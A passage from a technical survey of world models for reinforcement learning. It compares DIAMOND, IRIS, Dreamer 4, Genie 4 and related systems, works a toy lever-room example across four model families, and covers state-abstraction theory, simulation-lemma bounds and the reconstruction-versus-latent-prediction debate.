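Because the model samples each token and conditions the later ones on it, a frame can show a cat on the left or on the right without blending the two. Discrete codes also help keep errors from building up over a rollout. However, a short list of codes loses some of the image's detail, while a longer list needs more computation, and IRIS already calls its network 16 times per frame.

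### DIAMOND and the importance of small details

Alonso and colleagues built DIAMOND, a reinforcement learning agent that trains inside a diffusion model, because they suspected that such compression loses details that matter for control. Their example is driving, where a distant traffic light or pedestrian takes up few pixels but should change what the car does.

DIAMOND's world model is small, with about 4 million parameters. It takes a few past frames stacked with the noisy one and generates each new frame in three denoising steps. A separate recurrent network predicts the reward and whether the game is over, because a video model generates only frames and the policy needs rewards to learn. Like Dreamer, the agent alternates between playing the game, retraining the model and training its policy on imagined rollouts.

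Alonso and colleagues compared the world models of DIAMOND and IRIS directly by training both on the same recordings of expert play. In the game Asterix, IRIS drew an enemy that became a reward in the next frame, then an enemy again, then a reward again. In Breakout, its bricks and score were inconsistent. DIAMOND's frames had none of these errors. The errors cover only a few pixels, but confusing enemies with rewards makes it hard for a policy to learn which to avoid.

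They then tested the full agent on Atari 100k, the two-hour, 26-game benchmark that EfficientZero also used. The last row below gives the mean over all 26 games on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

| Game | DIAMOND | IRIS | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,699 | 854 | 932 |
| Breakout | 133 | 84 | 31 |
| Road Runner | 20,673 | 9,615 | 15,565 |
| Hero | 5,622 | 7,037 | 11,161 |
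| Bank Heist | 20 | 53 | 649 |
| Mean, human-normalised | 1.46 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

DIAMOND did very well in the first three games, where Alonso and colleagues say small details matter. Its agent is otherwise similar to IRIS's, so the world model probably explains most of the difference between their scores.

The overall average is less convincing. DIAMOND scored below DreamerV3 in 11 of the 26 games. Its mean was also higher than the 1.27 of STORM, a transformer-based relative of Dreamer, but about four fifths of that lead comes from Breakout. On the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, both score about 0.64. Two other agents, EfficientZero and the model-free BBF, did better on the benchmark than any of these, using techniques such as tree search that DIAMOND lacks. The experiment therefore supports the claim about details in games where a few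 pixels decide the outcome, but provides weaker evidence for other games.

### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

Unlike DIAMOND, which had to play the real game to collect data, Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing it. Hafner and colleagues trained it in three phases, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play with mouse and keyboard actions.

The world model consists of a tokenizer with 400 million parameters and a transformer with 1.6 billion. The tokenizer learns to compress frames by reconstructing them from partly masked copies. The transformer then learns to denoise the compressed next frame, given the past and the actions. The model predicts compressed video, which a decoder can turn into images for people to look at.

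To imitate the players, new outputs on the same transformer learn to predict their actions, as well as the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe. Information can flow from the rest of the network to the new inputs that name the task, but not from those inputs to the video prediction. Otherwise the model could learn that a player with the task "get a diamond" tends to find one, and show diamonds regardless of the actions.

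**Practice in imagination.** The policy then improves by training on rollouts inside the frozen model. As in DreamerV3, training favours actions whose returns exceed the value function's estimates, but it adds a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. The penalty keeps the policy close to behaviour in the model's training data, which also limits model exploitation.

Hafner and colleagues avoided another source of overly optimistic predictions. Half of each training batch consisted of clips in which a player completed a task. They used those clips for imitation but not for video prediction, because a model trained on them would learn that attempts usually succeed.

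In 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The version of OpenAI's earlier agent VPT without online practice rarely got beyond making sticks, despite training on about 100 times as much video. The practice phase helped most with the hardest items and made the agent faster.

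The agent got a diamond in only 0.7% of episodes, but a typical human player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one. At test time, a fixed sequence of prompts led the agent from one task to the next, so it did not work out the order itself. DreamerV3's diamond results aren't directly comparable, because that agent had simpler actions and could read its inventory directly.

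Hafner and colleagues also had a person use a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in several Minecraft simulators. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of Oasis, and none in Lucid.

### Learning actions from unlabelled video

Dreamer 4's recordings included every key press, but most video has no record of actions. There are at least three ways to use such video anyway.

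The first Genie model, from Google DeepMind, inferred *latent actions* from internet videos of 2D games. During training, an encoder $q$ sees the next frame as well as the past and summarises the change in a short code. A predictor $f$ then has to produce the next frame from the past and the code:

$$\tilde a_t=q(o_{\le t},o_{t+1}),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=f(o_{\le t},\tilde a_t).$$

If there are only eight possible codes, $\tilde a_t$ carries at most three bits, far too few to describe a frame. It lowers the loss most by encoding what can't be predicted from the past, such as whether the character jumped. After training, the encoder can be discarded and a player can choose the codes directly, like buttons on a controller. However, the loss doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from other unpredictable events. In a video from the robot vacuum cleaner, one code might come to mean "the cat jumps",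 which the robot can't choose.

VPT instead trained a network on a small set of labelled recordings to infer which keys a player had pressed, then used it to label 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. The labels are real actions rather than codes, but the method only works for a known set of controls.

Dreamer 4 can train on video without action labels. When a clip has no actions, the transformer receives a learned placeholder instead and predicts a wider range of outcomes. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all 2,541 hours of video, with actions for only part of it, and measured how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones. On a scale where 0% is the result with no actions and 100% is the result with all of them, the model with 100 hours of actions scored 85% on PSNR and 100% on SSIM, two standard measures of image similarity. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%.

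They also withheld all actions from two regions of the game, the Nether and the End, which look nothing like the main world. The model still reached 76% and 80% there, so what it had learned about the controls transferred. These predictions covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, in one game with one set of controls. Web video shows people, animals and machines that move in very different ways, and Hafner and colleagues leave pretraining on it to future work.

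### The large simulators in late 2026

The best-known systems are much bigger than DIAMOND, but there is much less published evidence about them. Wang and colleagues note that Genie 2 and Genie 3 have no formal paper, so outsiders know them mainly from announcements and clips.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026 and opened it to developers in November. It generates a scene with sound from text or an image, and the user can steer with a keyboard or change the scene by typing. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), it runs at 720p and 24 frames per second, with a delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds between a key press and the picture's response. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, continuous interaction is limited to around a minute, objects can drift, and interactions between several agents remain an open problem.

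So far, the evidence for Genie 4's physical accuracy and its usefulness for robots comes from demonstrations. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a watermelon bursting believably in one clip doesn't show that mass and momentum stay consistent across hundreds of variations, and that the launch included no reproducible physics benchmark. In the robot demonstration, a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a text caption while the video renders. This falls short of testing a robot policy, which outputs joint movements rather than captions.

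In February 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Genie 3. It generates lidar readings as well as video, and can turn a dashcam recording into a simulation. Engineers control it through the car's driving actions, the layout of the scene, or a description of the conditions. Its main purpose is to test cars in situations they rarely meet, such as tornadoes or encounters with elephants. The clips show that the model can produce such scenes, but it is harder to tell whether a car that copes with a generated tornado would cope with a real one, because there are so few real cases to compare.

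Nvidia's Cosmos is a platform for robots and vehicles. Zidan and colleagues list it beside Genie among the large systems that learn to simulate from unlabelled data. A related system, Cosmos Policy, combines video prediction with choosing actions. Planning with Cosmos was slow when Assran and colleagues compared it with V-JEPA 2-AC, taking four minutes per robot action. This is the most useful published figure on control with Cosmos.

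### Drift

Errors build up, as in any rollout, and after enough frames the picture may no longer resemble anything in the training data. How fast this happens depends on what the network learns to predict. DDPM, an older diffusion method, trains the network to predict the noise. When an image is nearly all noise, the network can predict the noise almost perfectly by copying its input, so it learns little about how to begin a new frame.

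DIAMOND uses a later formulation called EDM, which splits the denoiser into a copy of its input and a learned part $F$:

$$D=c_{\text{skip}}\,x+c_{\text{out}}\,F,\qquad c_{\text{skip}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the spread of the pixel values. At high noise $c_{\text{skip}}$ is close to zero, so $F$ has to produce the clean frame itself. At low noise $c_{\text{skip}}$ is close to one, and $F$ only has to remove what noise is left. In Breakout, DDPM rollouts with ten or fewer denoising steps quickly fell apart, while EDM rollouts looked stable for 1,000 frames even with one step.

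Dreamer 4 also predicts clean frames, in compressed form, and adds a little noise to past frames during generation so that small flaws in them have less effect on later frames. Neither remedy makes up for missing data. When Alonso and colleagues trained a larger version of DIAMOND's model on 87 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike, the model was more likely to drift in parts of the map that players seldom visited.

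### Weak response to actions

In recorded play, a model can often predict the next frame without using the action. A player who has placed three blocks in a row will probably place a fourth. A model that relies on this pattern predicts recordings very well but fails when an agent does something else. Oasis had this problem in the wall-building task, where it added large structures that nobody had built after the player had placed a few blocks. The Counter-Strike model let players jump again in mid-air because its recordings contained too few such attempts for it to learn that they have no effect.

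Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, consider this a more serious fault than poor image quality, because a plausible video that doesn't follow the robot's actions has limited value for control. The most direct remedy is to record more varied behaviour, including mistakes and pointless actions. A developer can check for the problem by starting several rollouts from the same frame with different actions and seeing whether the results differ as they should.

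The available controls matter too. Hafner and colleagues could not include Genie 3 in their Minecraft comparison because the model accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

### Lost memory of the scene

DIAMOND's model receives only a few recent frames. In its Counter-Strike version, when a player walked up to a wall until it filled the view, the model sometimes then generated a different part of the map or a new weapon. Alonso and colleagues expect more data and larger networks to fix many of the model's faults, but not this one.

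Dreamer 4's context is 9.6 seconds, at least six times as long as those of the earlier Minecraft simulators in the comparison. A robot vacuum cleaner using such a model would still lose all trace of the bedroom after a minute in the kitchen. Genie 4 has similar lapses. Popular AI collected viewers' observations of the launch footage, including a castle tower that changed from square to round in about ten seconds and a motorcyclist who gained a helmet that the prompt had ruled out. These anecdotes don't prove that the model lacks an internal map.

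Lengthening the context can address the problem but takes a lot of compute. A conventional game engine avoids the problem by storing the state of every object, so a locked door stays locked when it is out of view. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 learned simulators let a program read the state of an object or a physical parameter while the simulation runs. Without this access, rewards are also harder to define, because the designer can't check directly whether the door is locked and has to train another network to determine this from the image.

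### The cost of each step

Earlier versions of Dreamer train their policies on compact latent states, without generating images. A diffusion model must run a large network several times per frame. Hafner and colleagues describe how they made this fast enough for Dreamer 4 by starting from a standard diffusion transformer and changing it step by step. They measure quality by Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real clips. Lower values are better.

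| Cumulative change | Frames per second | Video distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 64 denoising steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 denoising steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Clean-frame prediction and loss, less weight on very noisy inputs | 9.1 | 102 |
| Cheaper attention and other changes for efficiency | 28.9 | 91 |
| Four times as many tokens per frame | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training recovers most of the quality lost by taking fewer steps. The network receives the step size $d$ as an input and learns to make one large step match two half-sized ones. If $v$ is the direction in which it moves the image and $\tau$ now runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean frame, the target is

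$$v(x,\tau,d)\approx\tfrac12\Big[v\big(x,\tau,\tfrac d2\big)+v\big(x',\tau+\tfrac d2,\tfrac d2\big)\Big],$$

where $x'$ is the image after the first half-step. The final model runs slightly faster than Minecraft's 20 updates per second on one high-end GPU. The quality scores come from 16-frame pieces of longer videos, so they register blur and distortion but would miss an object that changed after a few seconds.

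Training agents in the largest simulators is still expensive. Genie 4 costs developers about $6.05 per minute of video, according to 凤凰网, so 1,000 hours of experience would cost about $363,000.

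## What each objective keeps and discards, worked on one small problem

The example of leaves outside a window favors JEPAs, and the example of a clock on the wall favors MuZero. For a fairer comparison, this section applies all four families to the same problem, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### The room

An agent is in a room with a door and two levers. The first frame shows a card with an arrow pointing to the left or right lever, with equal odds, and the card never appears again. At every later step the agent pulls one lever and can also flip a lamp's switch. Pulling the lever that the arrow pointed to opens the door and earns a reward of 1, while pulling the other earns nothing. The next frame shows whether the door opened, and then the door shuts. The levers spring back after each pull, so no frame shows which one the agent pulled.

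The room also contains a television with eight pixels that turn on or off at random in each frame, and a clock whose hand moves through 16 positions.

| | Bits | Predictable? | Can the agent change it? | Does it matter for reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 1 | yes, it stays the same | no | yes |
| Door | 1 | only with the card | yes | yes |
| Television | 8 | no | no | no |
| Clock | 4 | yes | no | no |
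| Lamp | 1 | yes, given the action | yes | no |

After the first frame, each frame contains 14 bits: the door, television, clock and lamp. The best possible forecast needs only six bits from the past, for the card, clock and lamp. The television's current pixels don't help, because the next ones are independent of them. So suppose that the latent state has room for exactly six bits. (Real latent states are vectors of real numbers, but their capacity is limited too.)

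### What fits into six bits

**JEPA.** The encoder can lower its prediction error by dropping the television. The clock and lamp are predictable, so it can keep both, and the protection against collapse encourages it to keep some information. The usual predictor treats the clock and lamp alike because, as *Dueling World Models* (2026) points out, nothing in its structure separates what an action changes from what would have happened anyway.

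An encoder needs memory to keep the card. One that sees a single frame at a time can't retain it, and without it the door is as unpredictable as a television pixel. A recurrent JEPA can keep the card without any prediction error, and the card, clock and lamp exactly fill its six bits. With only five bits, it would have to drop the card, the lamp or part of the clock, and the loss would not favour keeping the card.

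**Recurrent belief state.** The ideal belief state for forecasting also consists of those six bits, but training by reconstruction can lead the encoder to store television pixels too. Storing a pixel reduces the reconstruction error by one bit but increases the divergence between the posterior and the prior by one bit, because the prior can't predict the pixel. These changes cancel out in the original likelihood bound. In DreamerV3, the encoder's own divergence penalty has a weight of only 0.1, so storing the pixel lowers the encoder's loss, and television pixels compete with everything else for space in the belief state.

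*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) shows a similar effect on synthetic data. A reconstruction objective recovered the underlying signal only when the latent state was nearly as large as the observation. An objective based on change over time recovered the signal but reconstructed the observation very poorly. An equal mix of the two, with 100 latent dimensions, reconstructed the observation nearly as well as the reconstruction objective alone and predicted the next latent state with almost 50 times less error.

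A control-oriented model like MuZero needs to keep only the card, which takes one bit. With a discount of 0.99, the state's value is $1/(1-0.99)=100$ whichever way the card's arrow points. The card affects only the action values, which are 100 for the correct lever and 99 for the wrong one, assuming correct pulls afterwards. Under the proper value equivalence of Grimm and colleagues, the model's clock could even run backwards. TD-MPC2, another control-oriented model, has a latent-consistency term that lets it keep the clock and lamp as well.

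**Generative model.** A video model has to draw all 14 bits, but it can sample new television pixels instead of storing old ones. It can use the card only while the first frame is in its context. After that, it can do no better than open the door half the time, whichever lever the agent pulls. Each frame would still look right, because a real door also opens half the time if the agent pulls levers at random. If the model first compresses each frame to six bits, it also loses some of the picture, and an ordinary pixel loss gives the most weight to whatever covers the most screen.

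### A better likelihood with half the reward

Two models of the room both predict the clock and lamp perfectly, but each has one flaw. Model A retains the information from the card and always predicts the door correctly, but it gives each television pixel a probability of 0.75 of being on, when the true probability is 0.5. Model B gives the pixels the correct probability but discards the information from the card, so it gives the door a 50% chance of opening.

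The standard score is the average number of bits of surprise per frame, $-\log_2 \hat p(o_{t+1})$, and lower is better. For A, each television pixel costs

$$-\tfrac12\log_2 0.75-\tfrac12\log_2 0.25\approx1.21\text{ bits},$$

and the door costs nothing. For B, each pixel costs one bit and so does the door.

| | Television | Door | Total bits per frame | Average reward per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
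| Model A | 9.66 | 0 | 9.66 | 1 |
| Model B | 8.00 | 1 | 9.00 | 0.5 |

Model B has the higher likelihood, but an agent that plans with model A earns twice as much reward. Likelihood is not entirely misleading, since a perfect model would score 8.00 and allow the agent to earn the full reward. But it gives a bit of information about the television the same weight as a bit about the door.

Dreamer and many other models also predict the reward. If we score that prediction separately, B's coin flip adds another bit and brings its total to 10.00, which puts A ahead. A leads only because the television is small. With 8,000 pixels, giving each one a probability of just 0.507 would add about 1.1 bits per frame to A's total, more than B loses by having no information about the door. The extra reward term could offset that, but a probability of 0.51 would add about 2.3 bits and put B ahead again. A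 designer can give the reward term more weight, but the right weight depends on how much irrelevant detail is on the screen.

### Changing the reward

Suppose the door no longer gives a reward, and the agent instead earns 1 for every frame in which the lamp is on. Models A and B both predict the lamp perfectly, so both now support the best policy, and the difference that halved B's reward no longer matters.

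The MuZero-style model fails because its latent state holds only one bit, which is about the card. A new reward predictor attached to that state has no information about the lamp, so the model needs new experience to retrain its encoder. A JEPA that kept the lamp needs only a picture of the room with the lamp on as its goal. The clock in that picture will usually show the wrong time, but if the clock and lamp occupy separate latent coordinates, the clock adds the same amount to the distance from the goal for every plan of a given length.

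A third reward is a problem for the JEPA. Suppose the left lever now gives the reward if the television's first pixel is on, and the right lever gives it if the pixel is off. The pixel is impossible to predict, but the agent needs its current value to choose a lever. The table shows which latent states contain enough information for each reward, assuming the designer can fit a new reward predictor but can't retrain the encoder.

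| Model trained before the change | Door, using the card | Lamp | Television pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, one frame at a time | no | yes | no |
| JEPA with memory | if it kept the card | yes | no |
| Belief state trained by reconstruction | if there is room | if there is room | if there is room |
| MuZero-style, trained on the door | yes | no | no |
| Video model | while the card is in context | yes | yes |

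Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested almost exactly this third case. The images were 12 by 12 pixels with a predictable moving background. A patch in one corner showed a random bit, redrawn at each step, and the agent earned a reward for matching its action to that bit. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with each objective, then tested whether a linear readout could recover the bit from the latent state.

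Reconstruction retained the bit perfectly, along with irrelevant features in other versions of the task. A JEPA's readout was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. The JEPA had not collapsed, and enlarging its latent state from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the figure only to 56%. Training the encoder to recover the agent's random actions didn't help, because those actions have no effect on the bit. Adding reward prediction to the JEPA fixed the problem completely. With reward labels on only 2% of transitions, the readout was right 77% of the time. The images were small and synthetic, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

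In the same example, the six bits for card, clock and lamp are enough to forecast every future frame as well as possible, but they are not enough to choose a lever because they don't include the television's current pixel. Kim (2026) makes the general point in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a state sufficient for prediction need not be sufficient for control. An exact belief about the full hidden state, including what the television shows now, is sufficient for control under any reward defined on that state, but it needs more than six bits.

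### Which distinctions can a model erase?

A *state abstraction* is a rule that groups states together and treats each group as a single state. Li, Walsh and Littman put the main kinds in order in 2006. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the five rules, which run from strict to loose. Two states can share a group if they have:

1. the same expected reward for each action, and the same probabilities of moving to each group (*bisimulation*);
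2. the same value for each action under every policy;
3. the same value for each action under the best policy, written $Q^*$;
4. the same best action, with the same value;
5. the same best action.

Planning with any of the first four gives a policy that is optimal in the original problem. The fifth can fail. It may merge a state near the goal with one far away just because the agent should move right in both. The planner then gives both states the same value, which can lead it to choose a bad action in other states.

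Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where each state has two coordinates, a colour, and a counter. The colour affects only the cost of an action that is never worth taking. The third rule must keep both coordinates and the colour, while the fourth keeps just the coordinates. The fifth keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with that coordinate alone is suboptimal.

The room with the levers has 32,768 combinations of card, door, clock, lamp and television. Under the original reward, even bisimulation, the strictest rule, reduces them to two groups, one for each direction of the arrow. It can discard this much because it requires the model to predict only the next *group*, not the next frame.

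The agent can't see the card after the first frame, so it has to group histories rather than states. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call a summary of the history an *information state* if it is enough to predict the expected reward and its own next value. The card alone qualifies, because it predicts the reward for either lever and its next value is the same card. Subramanian and colleagues prove that planning with an information state is optimal, even if the information state can't predict the next observation.

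They also allow for errors. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the expected reward and $\delta$ the largest total-variation error in the next latent state. (The total-variation error is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.) If $\alpha_t$ is the bound on the value error at step $t$, then

$$\alpha_t=\epsilon+\delta\,\operatorname{span}(\hat V_{t+1})+\alpha_{t+1},$$

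where $\operatorname{span}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the model. The bound starts at zero after the last step and grows backwards from there. The policy that looks best in the model loses at most $2\alpha_t$.

Model B shows that the bound can be exact. If we ignore the irrelevant features, its latent state is constant, so the model predicts the next latent state perfectly and $\delta=0$. But it predicts a reward of ½ when the true reward is 0 or 1, so $\epsilon=\tfrac12$. Over 100 pulls without discounting, the bound on the value error is 50, and the bound on the lost reward is 100. An agent that breaks ties by always pulling the left lever loses all 100 when the arrow points right.

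In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) connect these ideas to the losses used in practice by showing that a latent state which predicts the reward and its own next value contains enough information to determine $Q^*$, and therefore to act optimally. A belief state that predicts observations and rewards also meets this condition, but a latent state can meet it without predicting observations. Predicting the next latent state without the reward is not enough, because the encoder can collapse.

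A separate reward loss isn't always necessary. If the latent state predicts itself and gives the correct $Q^*$, the reward follows from

$$r(z,a)=Q^*(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(z',a')\big].$$

In the room, this gives $100-0.99\times100=1$ for the correct lever and $99-99=0$ for the wrong one.

Ni and colleagues classify EfficientZero and the original TD-MPC as predicting both rewards and latent states. They list MuZero's learned abstraction as unknown because MuZero has no loss that trains it to predict its next latent state. Their result requires the right distribution over next latent states, but TD-MPC's squared error only trains the model to predict the average.

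### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* is the classic bound on how far a model's values can be from the real ones. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's expected reward is off by at most $\epsilon$, and its next-state probabilities have a total-variation error of at most $\delta$. Then for any policy,

$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

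The second term contains a square because the model can misplace probability at every step, and each error can affect all later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, no reward error and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is $0.99\times0.001/0.0001=9.9$, where the highest possible value is 100. With $\delta=0.01$ the bound is 99, which is almost useless.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic bound is too pessimistic for larger errors. It lets the model misplace the same amount of probability again at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions must still overlap, and prove that

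$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

| One-step error $\delta$ | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |

No tighter bound is possible under these assumptions. For example, a model might be perfect except that it gives each pull a 1% chance of jamming the door for good. It would value the room at only 50.3 for an agent that pulls the correct lever, when the real value is 100. The loss from planning in a wrong model can be up to twice the value error, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate another.

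These bounds depend heavily on which state we use to measure the error. Over whole frames, Model A has a total-variation error of 0.53 because of the television, and Model B has an error of 0.50 because of the door. B therefore scores better on this measure too, and Lobel and Parr's bound for A is about 98 out of 100, even though A's values are exactly right. If we group states by the card, A's error and bound are both zero. So we need to know which distinctions matter to get a tight guarantee, and the four families disagree about which ones do.

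| Family | What it predicts | Main loss | What it tends to discard | Natural use | Natural metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive representations | next latent state | latent error plus protection against collapse | whatever is hard to predict | planning towards goal images | share of goals reached |
| Recurrent belief state | observations, rewards and its own next state | reconstruction, reward error and divergence | details that don't fit; old events that memory has overwritten | training a policy when much is hidden | return on tasks that need memory |
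| Control-oriented | rewards and values, sometimes policies | errors in those predictions | whatever doesn't affect the reward | planning for a fixed reward | return, and value error across policies |
| Generative | next frame | denoising error or token likelihood | events older than its context; fine detail lost in compression | evaluating policies and producing data | agreement with real outcomes under the same actions |

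## Does reconstructing observations help or hurt control?

In the example of the room with the levers, training with a reconstruction loss meant that the television's pixels could take up capacity in the latent state that would otherwise represent the card. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in trained agents.

Critics object that a pixel loss weights everything by its area. Suppose a 64 by 64 image shows a bright, four-pixel ball on a dark floor, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the ball adds about $4\times1^2=4$ to the squared error. Getting each of the other 4,092 pixels wrong by 0.03 adds $4092\times0.03^2\approx3.7$. Correcting these small background errors therefore reduces the loss almost as much as drawing the ball.

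Defenders of reconstruction reply that each frame supplies thousands of training targets, even before the first reward, and that the encoder can't collapse because a constant latent state can't reproduce changing images. Anything the latent state omits also adds some reconstruction error, so training encourages the model to keep small objects (DIAMOND's designers made a similar argument for visual detail). *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) accepts that accurate reward prediction should be enough in principle, but says that reconstruction gives Dreamer a richer signal and works well when there is little distraction. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) found that reconstruction can help prevent collapse when rewards are rare, but that with distractors it can make training diverge until the agent learns nothing.

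### Swapping the loss inside Dreamer

The most useful tests keep Dreamer's memory and policy training and replace its image decoder. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, compare the latent state with the encoder's embedding of the same image. Let $y_t$ be that embedding, $k_t$ a linear projection of the latent state, and $C_{ij}$ the correlation over a batch between entry $i$ of $k_t$ and entry $j$ of $y_t$. The loss that replaces reconstruction is

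$$\mathcal L=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2 .$$

The first sum pushes each entry of the projection to correlate with the matching entry of the embedding. The second discourages different entries from carrying the same information. A constant latent state correlates with nothing, so it receives the full penalty from the first sum.

R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It trained 1.59 times as fast as a DreamerV3 implementation in the same codebase and 1.5 times as fast as the official one. Morihira and colleagues then shrank the important objects in five control tasks, for example making a pole one twentieth of its normal width, and R2-Dreamer scored highest by a wide margin. This counts against the claim that reconstruction helps a model retain small objects, at least when the model must compress the whole image into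 a compact latent state. DIAMOND's evidence came from a model that generates full frames without such a bottleneck.

Removing the decoder is not enough by itself. DreamerPro, an earlier decoder-free agent, assigns images to learned clusters and trains on randomly shifted copies of the images. When Morihira and colleagues removed the shifts, its performance fell nearly to the level of a Dreamer with no visual loss. Adding shifts to R2-Dreamer made it worse on tasks with tiny objects.

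A loss computed only from the current frame does little to train memory. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces NE-Dreamer, which uses the same correlation loss but compares the *next* image's embedding with a prediction. A small transformer makes that prediction from the latent states and actions so far. On each of four memory-heavy "Rooms" tasks from DMLab, NE-Dreamer scored much higher than DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro. In these tests, every world-model agent had 12 million parameters and trained for 50 million steps in each of five runs. On the 20 standard control tasks, NE-Dreamer roughly tied with the other three.

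The ablations make it harder to attribute this result to removing pixel reconstruction. Performance collapsed on all four tasks without the transformer, and nearly all of the gain disappeared when the transformer was kept but the target was the current embedding instead of the next one. NE-Dreamer thus differs from DreamerV3 in what it predicts, which time step it predicts, and which network it uses. The experiment doesn't include a decoder that predicts the next frame through the same transformer, so it is strong evidence for predicting ahead but weaker evidence against reconstruction. Bredis and colleagues also point out that their tasks depend more on long-term structure than on fine visual detail.

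One check in the NE-Dreamer paper does count against the usual reconstruction loss. In it, a new decoder learned to turn each agent's frozen latent states back into images. The relevant objects stayed visible from frame to frame in NE-Dreamer's images but appeared and then faded in Dreamer's, even though Dreamer's loss rewards reconstructing them.

Dreamer-CDP, from Hauri and Zenke, also predicts the next embedding, but directly from Dreamer's recurrent memory. On Crafter, a simplified 2D relative of Minecraft, it scored 16.2%, compared with a published 14.5% for DreamerV3, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.10$). Crafter's score gives extra weight to rare achievements, and DreamerV3 earned more total reward, 11.7 against 9.8. Without the embedding-prediction loss, Dreamer-CDP scored only 3.2%. Prioritised replay, which changes which stored experiences the agent replays,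 raised the score more than changing the loss did, reaching 19.4%.

| Agent | What replaces the decoder | Ahead of DreamerV3 | About level | Behind DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | current embedding | tiny objects; training speed | standard control, robot arm | – |
| NE-Dreamer | next embedding, through a transformer | four memory tasks | standard control | – |
| Dreamer-CDP | next embedding, from memory | – | Crafter score | Crafter reward |
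| DreamerPro | clusters and shifted images | – | standard control | Crafter score (4.7%); training speed |

### Giving autoencoders the same advantages

Many comparisons are unfair to reconstruction because the JEPA learns to predict the future while the autoencoder only reconstructs the current observation. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, tried to remove this difference on a problem with a known answer. Each observation consists of 20 numbers that mix a four-dimensional signal with a four-dimensional distractor, plus a little noise. Each model compresses an observation into four numbers, and a linear readout then estimates the signal from those four numbers.

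As the distractor grew stronger, a variational autoencoder's score fell to zero while a JEPA's stayed high. Also training the autoencoder to reconstruct the next observation raised its score to between 10% and 20%. Untrained random projections scored higher than both autoencoders, so training the encoder to reconstruct was worse than not training it.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, showed why. At high noise, the first four components captured the distractor and the next four captured the signal. A model with eight numbers could have kept both, but with only four it kept the distractor, which varied more.

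Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder with a larger latent state. It uses every component for reconstruction, while a learned gate selects four for prediction. This model matched or beat the JEPA except when there was no distractor, where the gate had trouble telling signal from empty components. The system is linear and tiny, and Potapov and colleagues draw no general conclusion about reconstruction. But their result suggests that much of the damage comes from using reconstruction when the latent state is too small and the model has no way to select what is predictable.

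### Predictable and unpredictable distractors

A simplified calculation shows why the two losses fail in different places. Suppose that a scene consists of independent features of equal size, and that the latent state has room for only some of them. Let $A_j$ be the pixel error caused by leaving out feature $j$, and $U_j$ the part of its next value that the present doesn't reveal. Then, roughly,

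$$\text{pixel loss}\approx\sum_{j\ \text{omitted}}A_j,\qquad \text{latent loss}\approx\sum_{j\ \text{kept}}U_j .$$

A busy street behind the robot is like the television in that both $A_j$ and $U_j$ are large, so the pixel model uses capacity on it and the latent predictor drops it. A stain on the camera lens is perfectly predictable, so $U_j=0$, and the latent predictor encodes it ahead of anything that moves. The pixel model may store the stain too, but leaving out the robot still adds to its loss, whereas the latent predictor's loss has no term for a missing robot.

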